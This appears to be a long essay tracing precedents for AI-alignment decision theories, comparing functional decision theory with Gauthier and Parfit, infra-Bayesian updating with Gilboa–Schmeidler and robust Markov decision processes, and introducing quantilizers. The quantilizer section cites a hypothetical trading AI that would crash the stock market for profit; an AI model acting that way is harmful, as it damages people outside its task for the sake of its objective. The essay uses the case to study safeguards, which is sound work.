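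The same disagreement can arise with promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer who returns his neighbor's help ends up with 8 if he is lucky (probability 0.8) and 0 if he isn't. If neither helps, he gets 5. An unconditional promise to return the help is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him, so he would like to make one. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so by the criterion he should break it. The neighbor expects only 8 from a promise that holds only in good luck, and he would get 9 by working alone, so he declines. An FDT farmer whose neighbor could predict him would keep the promise in bad luck too, and would do better on average.

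Gauthier's earlier view agrees with FDT about the letter. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes how Gauthier changed his mind. Parfit imagined two people on a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb, and the victim sensibly makes himself disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat and die, because the disposition had been worth acquiring. He later held that people need not stick to a disposition after learning that it has made their lives go worse.

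In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier says that the same thought undercuts his earlier defense of nuclear deterrence. An agent who carries out a failed threat disregards what she has learned, that making the threat was a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the same worry about the letter and reject it. What their agent observes changes only which output of the function she considers. The only work by Gauthier in their references is *Assure and Threaten*, where he gave up the position closest to theirs.

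### Who noticed the likeness

Yudkowsky and Soares include Gauthier in their list of "reminiscent" ideas but never explain the resemblance. A draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, names him in a similar list. The references in the public version of *Functional Decision Theory* still omit both works that Schwarz found missing, *Morals by Agreement* and Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory".

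The missing works weren't hard to find. The fourth footnote of *Assure and Threaten* cites the relevant chapter of *Morals by Agreement* and lists Gauthier's 1989 paper "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor" among those his argument builds on. So Gauthier had connected his theory with Newcomb's problem nearly thirty years before FDT appeared. Yudkowsky and Soares also took the hitchhiker from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, which, as Parfit notes, contains an early reply to Gauthier.

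None of this shows that Yudkowsky got the idea from Gauthier. Yudkowsky published an earlier version, timeless decision theory, in 2010, and the programmer Wei Dai posted a related proposal on LessWrong in 2009. The 2017 citation is no evidence of what either had read when they wrote these earlier proposals. But both sides were working on the same few puzzles, and puzzles where predictors reward a certain kind of agent suggest theories that recommend being that kind of agent. The match is therefore weaker evidence of a natural concept than if the two sides had started from unrelated problems.

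Several philosophers had reached similar positions in the meantime. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), groups many of them around the idea of binding, or committing one's future self to an act so firmly that no decision remains to be made. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent who knows Newcomb's problem is coming should bind herself to take one box if she can. Wolfgang Spohn suggested that we should all do so in advance, in case we ever face the problem. One can then drop the binding and say that an agent should deliberately choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose. Schwarz counts Fisher's theory, FDT and a theory that Christopher Meacham considered in 2010 as versions of this last view.

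Edward McClennen defended a closely related idea, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent adopts a plan and later carries it out because she adopted it. Schwarz cites him for the point that some agents could avoid a sure loss over a series of choices if they could bind themselves. Gauthier called McClennen's book "groundbreaking". The philosophers in this tradition were reading each other, so they don't all count as independent discoverers.

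### The old objections return

When FDT appeared, philosophers had been objecting to Gauthier's view for over thirty years. Parfit argued that a disposition can be in our interests to have and rational to acquire, but irrational to act on. Howard Sobel and Holly Smith raised similar objections.

In Parfit's most vivid case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane and so immune to threats. The robber sees him take it and gives up. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. These acts achieve nothing, since the drug has already convinced the robber that threats are useless. But they come from an advantageous disposition, so on Gauthier's view they are rational.

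FDT avoids this result. It endorses taking the drug but not burning the manuscripts, because the robber isn't responding to any prediction about manuscripts, so nothing good depends on a decision to burn them. FDT evaluates each decision by what depends on it, so an act doesn't become rational just because it comes from a useful state of mind. Yudkowsky and Soares could have claimed this as an improvement on Gauthier, but they don't discuss him.

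Another of Parfit's arguments is harder to avoid. He says that when a policy is good for someone, she needs the intention or the disposition, and the harmful acts that follow are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". Schwarz makes a similar objection to FDT. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you will never be in such a situation again. An FDT agent refuses to pay because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but Schwarz asks how that is "even relevant" when you are being blackmailed.

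The philosopher William MacAskill offered a more extreme example, which the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) quotes in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and taking the empty right box costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion times. She is long dead, and you are the last person in the universe. Under FDT you should take the left box, because that policy saves you $100 unless the predictor errs. This policy has the higher expected value unless you value your life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. Bentham's Bulldog objects that you can see the bomb, so you know that taking the left box will kill you.

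Yudkowsky and Soares answer Parfit's distinction by arguing that a predictor responds to what the agent will actually do, so she can't get the benefit of being someone who refuses and then pay. Gauthier and McClennen have to explain why an intention or plan that the agent formed earlier still binds her, whereas an FDT agent needs no earlier commitment because she evaluates the decision itself when she makes it. Yudkowsky and Soares's answer is a good one if the predictor is perfect, since an agent who would refuse never sees the letter. If the predictor sometimes errs, a few agents who would refuse do see it, and they lose a million dollars for a benefit that they personally didn't get.

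Some defenders answer that the agent can't be sure she is one of those few. In a reply to Schwarz that became well known on LessWrong, a commenter argued that the person holding the letter may be only a hypothetical version of the agent in the blackmailer's prediction. If so, refusing keeps the real letter from being sent. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real. Bentham's Bulldog adds that a selfish simulation would have no reason to care about the real agent's money, and that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious.

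The other main defense of FDT is that its agents end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be strange to hide textbooks on the correct decision theory from people we love for fear that believing the textbooks would make them do worse. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT. But among agents who have already received the letter, those who follow CDT do far better. He prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the problems arose, and admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

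Schwarz's later post challenges the claim about wealth with a case called "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, and people who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000 instead of $1,001,000. By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, this problem is unfair because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz thinks it is no more unfair than Newcomb's. A commenter replied that people often reward each other for being trustworthy, while demons of this sort are rare.

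That seems right about our world, but it is the kind of defense Gauthier would give, since in his formula the value of constraint depends on how common cooperators are and how easily people recognize each other. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a rule that wins in every fair problem, whatever the surroundings, and they concede that they can't yet define fairness formally.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a correct theory should recommend its own use, which CDT doesn't, since an agent following CDT would choose to stop following it in future problems. Gauthier had similarly argued that the standard theory of self-interest implies we should replace it with his. Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's reply that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because the two conflict, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe. By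 the same reasoning, CDT's recommendation to abandon itself can't establish that FDT is true, though it remains awkward for CDT.

The disagreement is partly about which question a decision theory should answer. Bentham's Bulldog grants that something like FDT may describe the dispositions worth having, but says that this is a question about how to program an AI, whereas decision theory is about which acts are rational. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve "rational" for procedures that a good theory endorses using. Someone designing an agent that others will predict has good reason to care about which procedure it should use, even if Parfit is right about the word "rational".

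Bentham's Bulldog's main objection, however, is one that Gauthier never had to face. A predictor seldom runs an exact copy of the agent's function. He argues that no fact settles whether the predictor's somewhat different function would also have returned something else if the agent's had, so FDT gives no advice even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Using the statistical correlation between the two functions instead would turn FDT into a version of EDT and bring back the smoking problem.

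MacAskill had raised a related problem using the example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours seems to depend on what the minus sign means to its users. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post replied that David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation may settle such cases, and that the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. Even if that is right, we could use the account only to determine when two systems run the same function, and most predictors run a merely similar one. Gauthier's p and q, by contrast, are ordinary frequencies, which one could estimate by watching how often people recognize and fool each other.

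## Infra-Bayesianism and maxmin expected utility

Vanessa Kosoy has been more open than Yudkowsky and Soares about earlier work that resembles her own. She and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and action in which an agent's beliefs are sets of probability distributions. Kosoy has said that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler already had an equivalent of its rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. They published the right formula, but recommended using it in a way that gives different answers from Kosoy's rule.

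### Ellsberg's urns

To calculate expected utility, an agent needs a probability for every state of the world. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which people don't seem to have these probabilities. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People say how much they would pay for a bet that wins $100 if a ball drawn from one of the urns is a certain color. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, reports that people usually value red and black equally within each urn but value both bets on the unknown urn less than those on the 50–50 urn.

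No single probability of red can explain this. If the probability of red in the unknown urn is *p*, and utility is proportional to money, the bet on red is worth 100*p* dollars and the bet on black is worth 100(1 − *p*). These add up to $100, so they can't both be worth less than $50.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the agent a whole set C of probability distributions. She judges each act by the distribution in C that is worst for it, and chooses the act *f* with the highest

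min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

This is maxmin expected utility. Suppose she thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The worst case for a bet on red is a 0.3 chance of red, so that bet is worth $30. The worst case for a bet on black is a 0.7 chance of red, so that bet is worth $30 too. Bets on the 50–50 urn are still worth $50.

The statistician Abraham Wald had already used the rule in 1950, as Pires (2002) notes in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. Gilboa and Schmeidler added a set of axioms that yield it. Most are standard: the agent can rank all acts consistently, her ranking has no sudden jumps, and she never prefers an act that is worse in every state.

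The unusual axiom is *uncertainty aversion*, under which a lottery between two equally good acts is at least as good as either. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which color to bet on. She then has a 50% chance of winning whatever the unknown urn contains, so the lottery is worth $50, though each bet alone is worth $30. In standard expected utility theory this is impossible, because a lottery between two equally good acts must be exactly as good as either.

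A sure payment can't act as a hedge in this way. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore kept the standard condition for sure outcomes only and called it *certainty independence*. If the agent prefers *f* to *g*, she must also prefer a lottery between *f* and a sure outcome to the same lottery between *g* and that outcome. They proved that an agent satisfies all the axioms exactly when her choices follow the maxmin rule for some utility function and some closed, convex set of distributions. The set is unique unless she is indifferent between all options. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and adding these averages never changes the worst case. Researchers call such a set a *credal set* and the broader study of such beliefs *imprecise probability*.

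### A learner smaller than its world

Kosoy and Appel wanted to prove guarantees about learning machines, not describe how people bet. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and raises the probability of those that predict well. If the true world is on the list, the learner's predictions will converge to the truth. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), posted under the usernames Vanessa and Diffractor, Kosoy and Appel point out that the true world can't be on the list. A learner has to be able to compute with its hypotheses, and the world is more complex than the learner, partly because it contains the learner. Learning theorists call this the *non-realizable* case.

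The omission can worsen predictions even about parts of the world that the learner could have understood. Suppose it sees a long sequence of bits, where 90% of the even-numbered bits are 0 and 90% of the odd-numbered bits are 1. Hypothesis A is right about the even bits but treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses. Hypothesis B is right about the odd bits but gives each even bit only a 60% chance of being 0. B predicts better overall, because A loses an average of about 0.37 in log probability on each odd bit, while B loses about 0.23 on each even bit. The learner becomes nearly certain of B and keeps predicting the even bits badly, even though it had a correct hypothesis about them from the start.

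An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be about only part of the world. "The even bits are all 0" becomes the set of all distributions in which they are 0, whatever happens to the odd bits. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have, in effect, a dogmatic belief that the world is computationally simple, because all their hypotheses are. An infra-Bayesian can leave the hard part open. She gives each set Cᵢ a prior weight wᵢ, and chooses the policy π that maximizes

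Σᵢ wᵢ × (min over P in Cᵢ of the expected utility of π under P)

If the true world lies in one of the sets, she can learn this and count on at least the worst-case utility for that set. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why she shouldn't average over each set. Kosoy answered that the average is again a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the odd bits, so the original problem returns.

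She also pointed out that merging all the weighted sets into one convex set does not change any choice. The result is exactly the rule from 1989. Kosoy said in the same interview that she had started from imprecise probability, so this part of the theory was not an independent discovery. She had not read much about imprecise probability when she had the idea, and had probably only heard of it in general terms.

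### Two environments and a coin

An agent that learns over time also needs dynamic consistency, which means that it still prefers the plan it made in advance when the time comes to carry it out. An agent that maximizes ordinary expected utility is dynamically consistent if it updates by Bayes' rule, but one that uses the maxmin rule can easily fail to be, as an example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows.

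An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a payoff. She doesn't know which of two environments she is in, and she assigns them no probabilities.

| Coin | Agent says | Payoff in COPY | Payoff in REVERSE HEADS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | "heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | "tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

If the coin lands tails, she should say "tails", which helps in COPY and costs nothing in REVERSE HEADS. It remains to decide what to say on heads. Viewed in advance, the two plans are worth

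- "tails" on heads: ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 in COPY, and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so at least 0.5
- "heads" on heads: ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 in COPY, and ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so at least 0.25

She should plan to say "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads. The obvious way to update a set of distributions is to update each one separately by Bayes' rule. Both environments gave heads a probability of ½, so both stay in the set. "Heads" yields 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" yields 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers guarantee only 0, so she no longer has any reason to follow her plan.

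A small change turns this tie into a mistake. If saying "heads" on heads pays 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0, that plan still guarantees only 0.3 in advance, while saying "tails" guarantees 0.5. But after the update, "heads" guarantees 0.1 and "tails" guarantees 0, so the agent switches to "heads".

The trouble comes from forgetting about tails. COPY was the environment in which the agent would have done well on tails, so in advance it was less of a worry than REVERSE HEADS. Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to carry along the utility that each environment would have yielded on the branch not taken. On tails the agent would have earned 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, each with a probability of ½. After seeing heads, she therefore evaluates an answer as

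- in COPY: ½ × (its payoff) + ½
- in REVERSE HEADS: ½ × (its payoff) + ¼

For "heads" this gives 1 and 0.25, and for "tails" it gives 0.5 and 0.75. These are the numbers from the original plan, so she says "tails".

The ½ in front is the probability of heads in each environment. Ordinary updating would scale it up to 1 and drop the constant at the end. Kosoy uses the term *a-measure* for a distribution with a scaling factor and an added constant. In the general case, infra-Bayesian beliefs are convex sets of a-measures.

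The constants depend on what the agent would have done on tails, so her best choice on heads depends on her behavior on a branch she knows didn't happen. Suppose she knows she would have foolishly said "heads" on tails. The constants then become 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. On heads, saying "heads" now guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0, so she should say "heads".

No ordinary credal set can represent the agent's preferences after heads. With the original constants, saying "tails" on heads is as good as a sure payment of 0.5 on heads. If we halve the payoffs of saying "tails", it is still as good as a sure 0.5, because the constants haven't changed. Under the maxmin rule with ordinary distributions, halving an act's payoffs always halves the sure payment it is worth. So an agent can satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms before the coin lands and violate certainty independence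 afterwards, just by sticking to her plan.

### The rule from 1993

According to the 2020 introduction, its authors "could find no good update rule" for sets of environments, so they moved to the more general objects. About twenty months later, in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy admitted that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent rule. She said they had expressed it as a ranking of policies, without the a-measures. She still claimed some credit for the mathematical form, and said that what was otherwise new was combining the rule with reinforcement learning (the theory of agents that learn from rewards) and applying it to problems like Newcomb's.

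Gilboa and Schmeidler circulated *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* as a working paper in 1991 and published it in 1993. As Pires explains it, they started from how an ordinary expected utility maximizer compares two acts, *f* and *g*, once she knows that an event E has happened. She can imagine that both acts would have led to the same outcome *h* if E had not happened. She then prefers *f* given E if, before learning anything, she would have preferred "*f* if E, otherwise *h*" to "*g* if E, otherwise *h*". The choice of *h* doesn't matter because it adds the same amount to the expected utility of both.

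Under the maxmin rule, the choice of *h* does matter, because it affects which distribution is the worst. So there is a family of update rules, one for each *h*. Kosoy's rule sets *h* to what the agent would have got on the other branch. In the coin example, *h* is 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, and multiplying by ½ gives the constants ½ and ¼.

But Gilboa and Schmeidler favored a different *h*, the best possible prize. They thought it suited a pessimist, who reacts to any news as if the best outcome would have happened otherwise. This choice amounts to *maximum likelihood* updating, in which the agent keeps only the distributions that gave E the highest probability and updates them by Bayes' rule. In the coin example, both environments gave heads the same probability, so she keeps both and faces the tie again.

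*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) provides a better test. An urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent's set of priors contains every distribution in which black has probability 1/3 and red has probability between 1/4 and 5/12. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she bets on black or red, and wins 1 if she is right. If it is yellow, she gets nothing in one version of the game and 1 in another.

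If yellow pays nothing, planning to bet on black guarantees 1/3, while planning to bet on red guarantees only 1/4. If yellow pays 1, planning to bet on red wins on every ball that isn't black, so it is worth exactly 2/3. Planning to bet on black wins on every ball that isn't red, which guarantees only 1 − 5/12 = 7/12. So she plans to bet on black when yellow pays nothing and on red when yellow pays 1.

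Then she learns that the ball isn't yellow. If she updates every distribution separately, the probability of black lies between 4/9 and 4/7. Betting on black guarantees at least a 4/9 chance of winning, and betting on red guarantees at least 3/7, so she bets on black in both versions. If she uses maximum likelihood, she keeps only the distribution that made yellow least likely, in which red has a probability of 5/12. Red is now more likely than black (5/9 against 4/9), so she bets on red in both versions.

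| If the ball is yellow, she gets | Plan in advance | After updating every distribution | After maximum likelihood updating | After carrying along the yellow payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Black | Black | Red | Black |
| 1 | Red | Black | Red | Red |

Maximum likelihood works when yellow pays 1 because 1 is the best prize, which happens to make *h* correct. No fixed *h* is correct for both versions. She bets on black both times if *h* is below ½ and on red both times if it is above ½, and she is indifferent if it is exactly ½.

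Kosoy was right that the formula had been in print since the early 1990s. But it is dynamically consistent only if *h* is chosen anew for each problem according to the agent's plan, and Hanany and Klibanoff say this kind of dependence is the sharpest difference between their rules and those of 1993. They class the existing rules for maxmin agents, including maximum likelihood, among models in which an agent may fail to carry out her plans.

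Their own solution keeps ordinary probabilities. The agent updates only some of her distributions, and which ones she updates depends on the problem. For example, when yellow pays nothing, she can update only those that make black at least as likely as red, and in the other version only those that make red at least as likely as black. They describe these update rules as the first to combine Ellsberg's pattern of choice with dynamic consistency for every event that has positive probability under all the agent's distributions.

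Keeping only the distribution in which black and red are equally likely would permit both planned bets, but it doesn't remove the dependence on the problem in general. Hanany and Klibanoff show this by adding an option that pays 19/36 on either color. The new option doesn't change the best plan in either version, but an agent who thinks black and red equally likely would now take it, because 19/36 is more than ½. For her to stick to black in one version and red in the other, the two updated sets must have no distribution in common.

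Their paper is therefore a closer precedent for the purpose of the infra-Bayesian rule than the 1993 paper is, although its mathematics is less similar. They credit the idea of letting later choices depend on earlier ones to earlier work by the economist Mark Machina and by McClennen, whose resolute agents carry out a plan because they adopted it.

Economists disagree about whether dynamic consistency should decide how an agent updates. Pires argued for updating every distribution, on the ground that a cautious agent shouldn't discard one unless she is sure it is wrong. Her main axiom applies when an act is exactly as good as some sure outcome once E has happened. It requires the agent to be indifferent in advance between that sure outcome and an arrangement that gives her the act if E happens and the sure outcome otherwise. In the urn example, a bet on black is worth 4/9 once she knows the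 ball isn't yellow. A bet that pays 1 on black, nothing on red and 4/9 on yellow is also worth 1/3 + ¼ × 4/9 = 4/9 in advance, as the axiom requires. This is a reasonable kind of coherence that doesn't require dynamic consistency.

The debate was still going when Kosoy and Appel were writing. In *Updating confidence in beliefs*, Hill (2022) proposed that an agent should keep the conditional beliefs she is more confident in and give up the others. Updating every distribution and maximum likelihood are both special cases of his rule, and Hill says it avoids their problems when the agent starts from complete ignorance.

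Kosoy's claim that the economists lacked her mathematical form also needs qualifying. Besides using a-measures, she describes infra-Bayesian beliefs as a function that takes any pattern of payoffs and returns its guaranteed value. For a single probability distribution this function is linear. For infra-Bayesian beliefs it is only concave, meaning that a mix of two patterns is worth at least the average of their values. Gilboa and Schmeidler used such a function to prove their theorem in 1989, but theirs also required that doubling all the payoffs doubles the value and that adding a constant to all the payoffs adds the same constant to the value. The infra-Bayesian version has to be more general to cover cases like the halved payoffs in the coin example.

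### Robust Markov decision processes

Operations researchers and control theorists had their own worst-case rule for sequences of decisions. In a *Markov decision process*, an agent moves between states, and her current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a *robust* Markov decision process they determine only a set of distributions, 𝒫(s, a), and she plans for the worst. If R(s, a) is the immediate reward and later rewards count for less by a factor γ, the value of being in state s is

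V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

Researchers had published ways of solving this equation by the mid-2000s. An agent can solve it backward, from later states to earlier ones. The equation has no term for branches not taken, and needs none because of an assumption called *rectangularity*. Under this assumption, "Murphy" (Diffractor and Vanessa's name for whatever picks the worst case) picks separately for each state and action.

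In the coin example, rectangularity would let Murphy use the payoffs of REVERSE HEADS after tails and those of COPY after heads. The tails branch then guarantees 0.5, both answers on heads guarantee 0, and both plans are worth 0.25 overall. The agent is indifferent both in advance and after seeing heads, so her preferences are consistent. But rectangularity also makes her more pessimistic, lowering her guarantee from 0.5 to 0.25. Infra-Bayesian updating lets her keep the higher guarantee when she knows that a single environment governs both branches.

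Economists had found a similar limit. Hanany and Klibanoff cite a 2003 model by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider in which maxmin agents can update consistently only on a restricted set of events.

The usual robust problem takes the sets 𝒫(s, a) as given, whereas Kosoy and Appel want the agent to learn which sets are right. Kosoy ends her thesis by suggesting an extension to Markov decision processes whose transition probabilities are credal sets, which are robust Markov decision processes with learning added. She notes that existing results on learning to play zero-sum games can already be read this way, but she cites nothing on robust Markov decision processes.

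### Predictors and the Nirvana trick

In the models of the economists and control theorists, who were not concerned with predictors, what happens depends on what the agent does, but not on what she would have done in other circumstances. Kosoy describes a problem that breaks this assumption, called *counterfactual mugging*. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives her $1,000,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads, so her reward on tails depends on her behavior on heads. A policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100 = $499,950.

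Kosoy and Appel represent such problems with what they call the Nirvana trick. They replace the predictor with a set of simple environments, each with a fixed prediction built in, and let Murphy choose among them. They then add a rule that if the agent ever acts contrary to the prediction, she goes to "Nirvana" and receives infinite reward. For Newcomb's problem this gives

| | Built-in prediction: one box | Built-in prediction: both boxes | Worst case |
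| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy never picks an environment that leads to Nirvana, so the agent plans as though the prediction will be correct and takes one box. Since the predictor is reliable, the agent never sees anything that contradicts this odd belief. It behaves much as functional decision theory recommends, but its behavior follows from a fully specified mathematical model.

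Kosoy told AXRP that she had introduced the trick as a hack. She and Appel later found a more natural way to formulate it. If a false prediction is impossible, the set of distributions that could follow one is empty. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by the usual convention, so the infinite reward follows from the maxmin rule. The infinite reward creates a problem for agents who randomize, because even a tiny chance of contradicting the prediction would make their expected reward infinite. The 2020 version therefore allows only deterministic policies.

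The trick also fails when the prediction is never tested. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to take just that box when she sees it full. Murphy can pick the environment in which the predictor expects her to take both. She then sees an empty box and can't prove the prediction wrong. Whatever she would do on seeing a full box, she is guaranteed only $1,000, so she has no reason to prefer the policy that an accurate predictor would reward with a full box. Counterfactual mugging doesn't have this problem, because there is a 50% chance that the coin lands heads and the prediction is tested. The trick therefore requires what Kosoy and Appel call *pseudocausality*, which means that choices in a situation with zero probability must not affect what happens.

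### Guarantees for learners

In learning theory, *regret* is how much less reward an agent gets than it could have if it had known the relevant facts from the start. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

Kosoy proved such a bound for the simplest kind of repeated choice, the multi-armed bandit, where an agent picks one of several options ("arms") in every round and observes an outcome. In the standard version, each arm has a fixed but unknown probability distribution. In hers, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set, and the outcome can come from any distribution in that set, a different one each time. She compares the agent's earnings with what the best arm would guarantee:

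regret = N × (worst-case average reward of the best arm) − (worst-case expected total reward of the algorithm)

where N is the number of rounds.

Kosoy's example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighborhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. Their total number of trips has a fixed average, which the city can learn. The city doesn't try to predict how the trips split between the two, which depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. A standard bandit model would need a stable distribution of traffic for each setting of the lights. Models that allow an adversary don't need this, but they do need the reward to vary in a regular way with the settings, which it may not do if drivers change their habits abruptly at some threshold.

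The algorithm combines optimism with pessimism. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. From these it picks the hypothesis whose best arm has the highest worst-case reward, and plays that arm until the results narrow the set substantially. Then it picks again. If the chosen hypothesis was too optimistic, the results will show it. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

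(R/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N + C × D_Z²

Here D_Z is the number of dimensions of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of independent conditions that a hypothesis places on the outcomes, and C is the range of possible rewards. R and S describe the geometry of the problem. The most important factor is √N, so with four times as many rounds, the average regret per round falls by about half. If hypotheses that recommend different arms are clearly enough separated, the regret grows only with the logarithm of N.

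The bound compares the agent's earnings only with the best worst-case guarantee, which may be far below what some arm would actually have earned. In the special case of ordinary linear bandits, the bound grows with the square of the number of dimensions, though other researchers had already achieved linear growth. Kosoy also left open how much computing time the algorithm needs.

The proof also requires exact equations, such as a fixed average for the total number of trips. This excludes the most familiar kind of credal set, a range of probabilities such as "between 0.3 and 0.7", which is the natural description of Ellsberg's unknown urn. That range is an inequality, and with only two possible outcomes, red and black, an equation either fixes the probability of red or leaves it completely open. Kosoy reports that simple bandits with hypotheses defined by such ranges often have poor regret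 bounds. An agent therefore cannot always efficiently learn the sets that economists use to describe people's choices.

Kosoy's thesis cites Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 paper as a classic but doesn't cite either the 1993 or the 2007 paper on updating, and its algorithm doesn't use the infra-Bayesian update rule. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy extended a much more general theory of regret bounds, which also covers reinforcement learning, to worst-case beliefs, though their bounds are not quite as tight as the originals.

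Readers on LessWrong have objected that planning for the worst case is needlessly paranoid. Diffractor and Vanessa had said in 2020 that an agent who isn't facing an adversary will do better than her guarantee. This is true, but she may still do much worse than she could have. In the coin example, an agent in COPY earns 0.5 on average with the maxmin plan, but she would have earned 1 by saying "heads" when the coin landed heads. Whether the guarantee justifies that loss depends on how likely COPY is, and she has no probability for it.

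## Quantilizers, KL-regularized control and tail-risk measures

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed quantilizers to guard against the worst case in what designers leave out of a utility function, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent guards against the worst case in what it doesn't know about the world. A quantilizer picks at random among the better actions in a trusted distribution instead of looking for the best action. Control theorists had for years used a different formula to keep agents close to a trusted distribution, and developers of language models adopted that formula. But the closest match to Taylor's mathematics is in finance, where the same distribution appears in a standard measure of how bad losses could get.

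### Picking from the top tenth

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If the most profitable plan would crash the market, an agent that maximizes expected profit will choose that plan.

A quantilizer needs a utility function U, a base distribution γ over actions, and a number q between 0 and 1. The base distribution might give the probability that a human would take each action. The agent

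1. ranks the actions by expected utility,
2. goes down the ranking until the actions it has collected have a total probability of q under γ,
3. picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ.

If the last action would take the total above q, only part of its probability counts. Here is the procedure with q = 0.1 on five invented plans, with profits in thousands of dollars:

| Plan | Expected profit | Base probability | Probability under the 0.1-quantilizer |
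| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit that crashes the market | 50 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Borrow to invest | 10 | 0.049 | 0.49 |
| Pick stocks carefully | 8 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Buy an index fund | 5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Keep cash | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

A maximizer would choose the exploit every time, while the quantilizer would choose it one time in a hundred. With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward 0, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions that have nonzero probability under that distribution.

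The quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base. Let c(a) be any hidden cost of an action, as long as it is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·c(a) = E_γ[c]/q

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Designers don't need to know what the hidden cost is, as long as they trust that the base distribution doesn't incur much of it.

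Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the most expected utility of any policy whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's for *every* possible cost function. One such function is 1 for a single action and 0 for all the others, so the policy can't make that action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does. The requirement therefore amounts to a cap on every action's probability. A quantilizer gets the most utility under these caps because it gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

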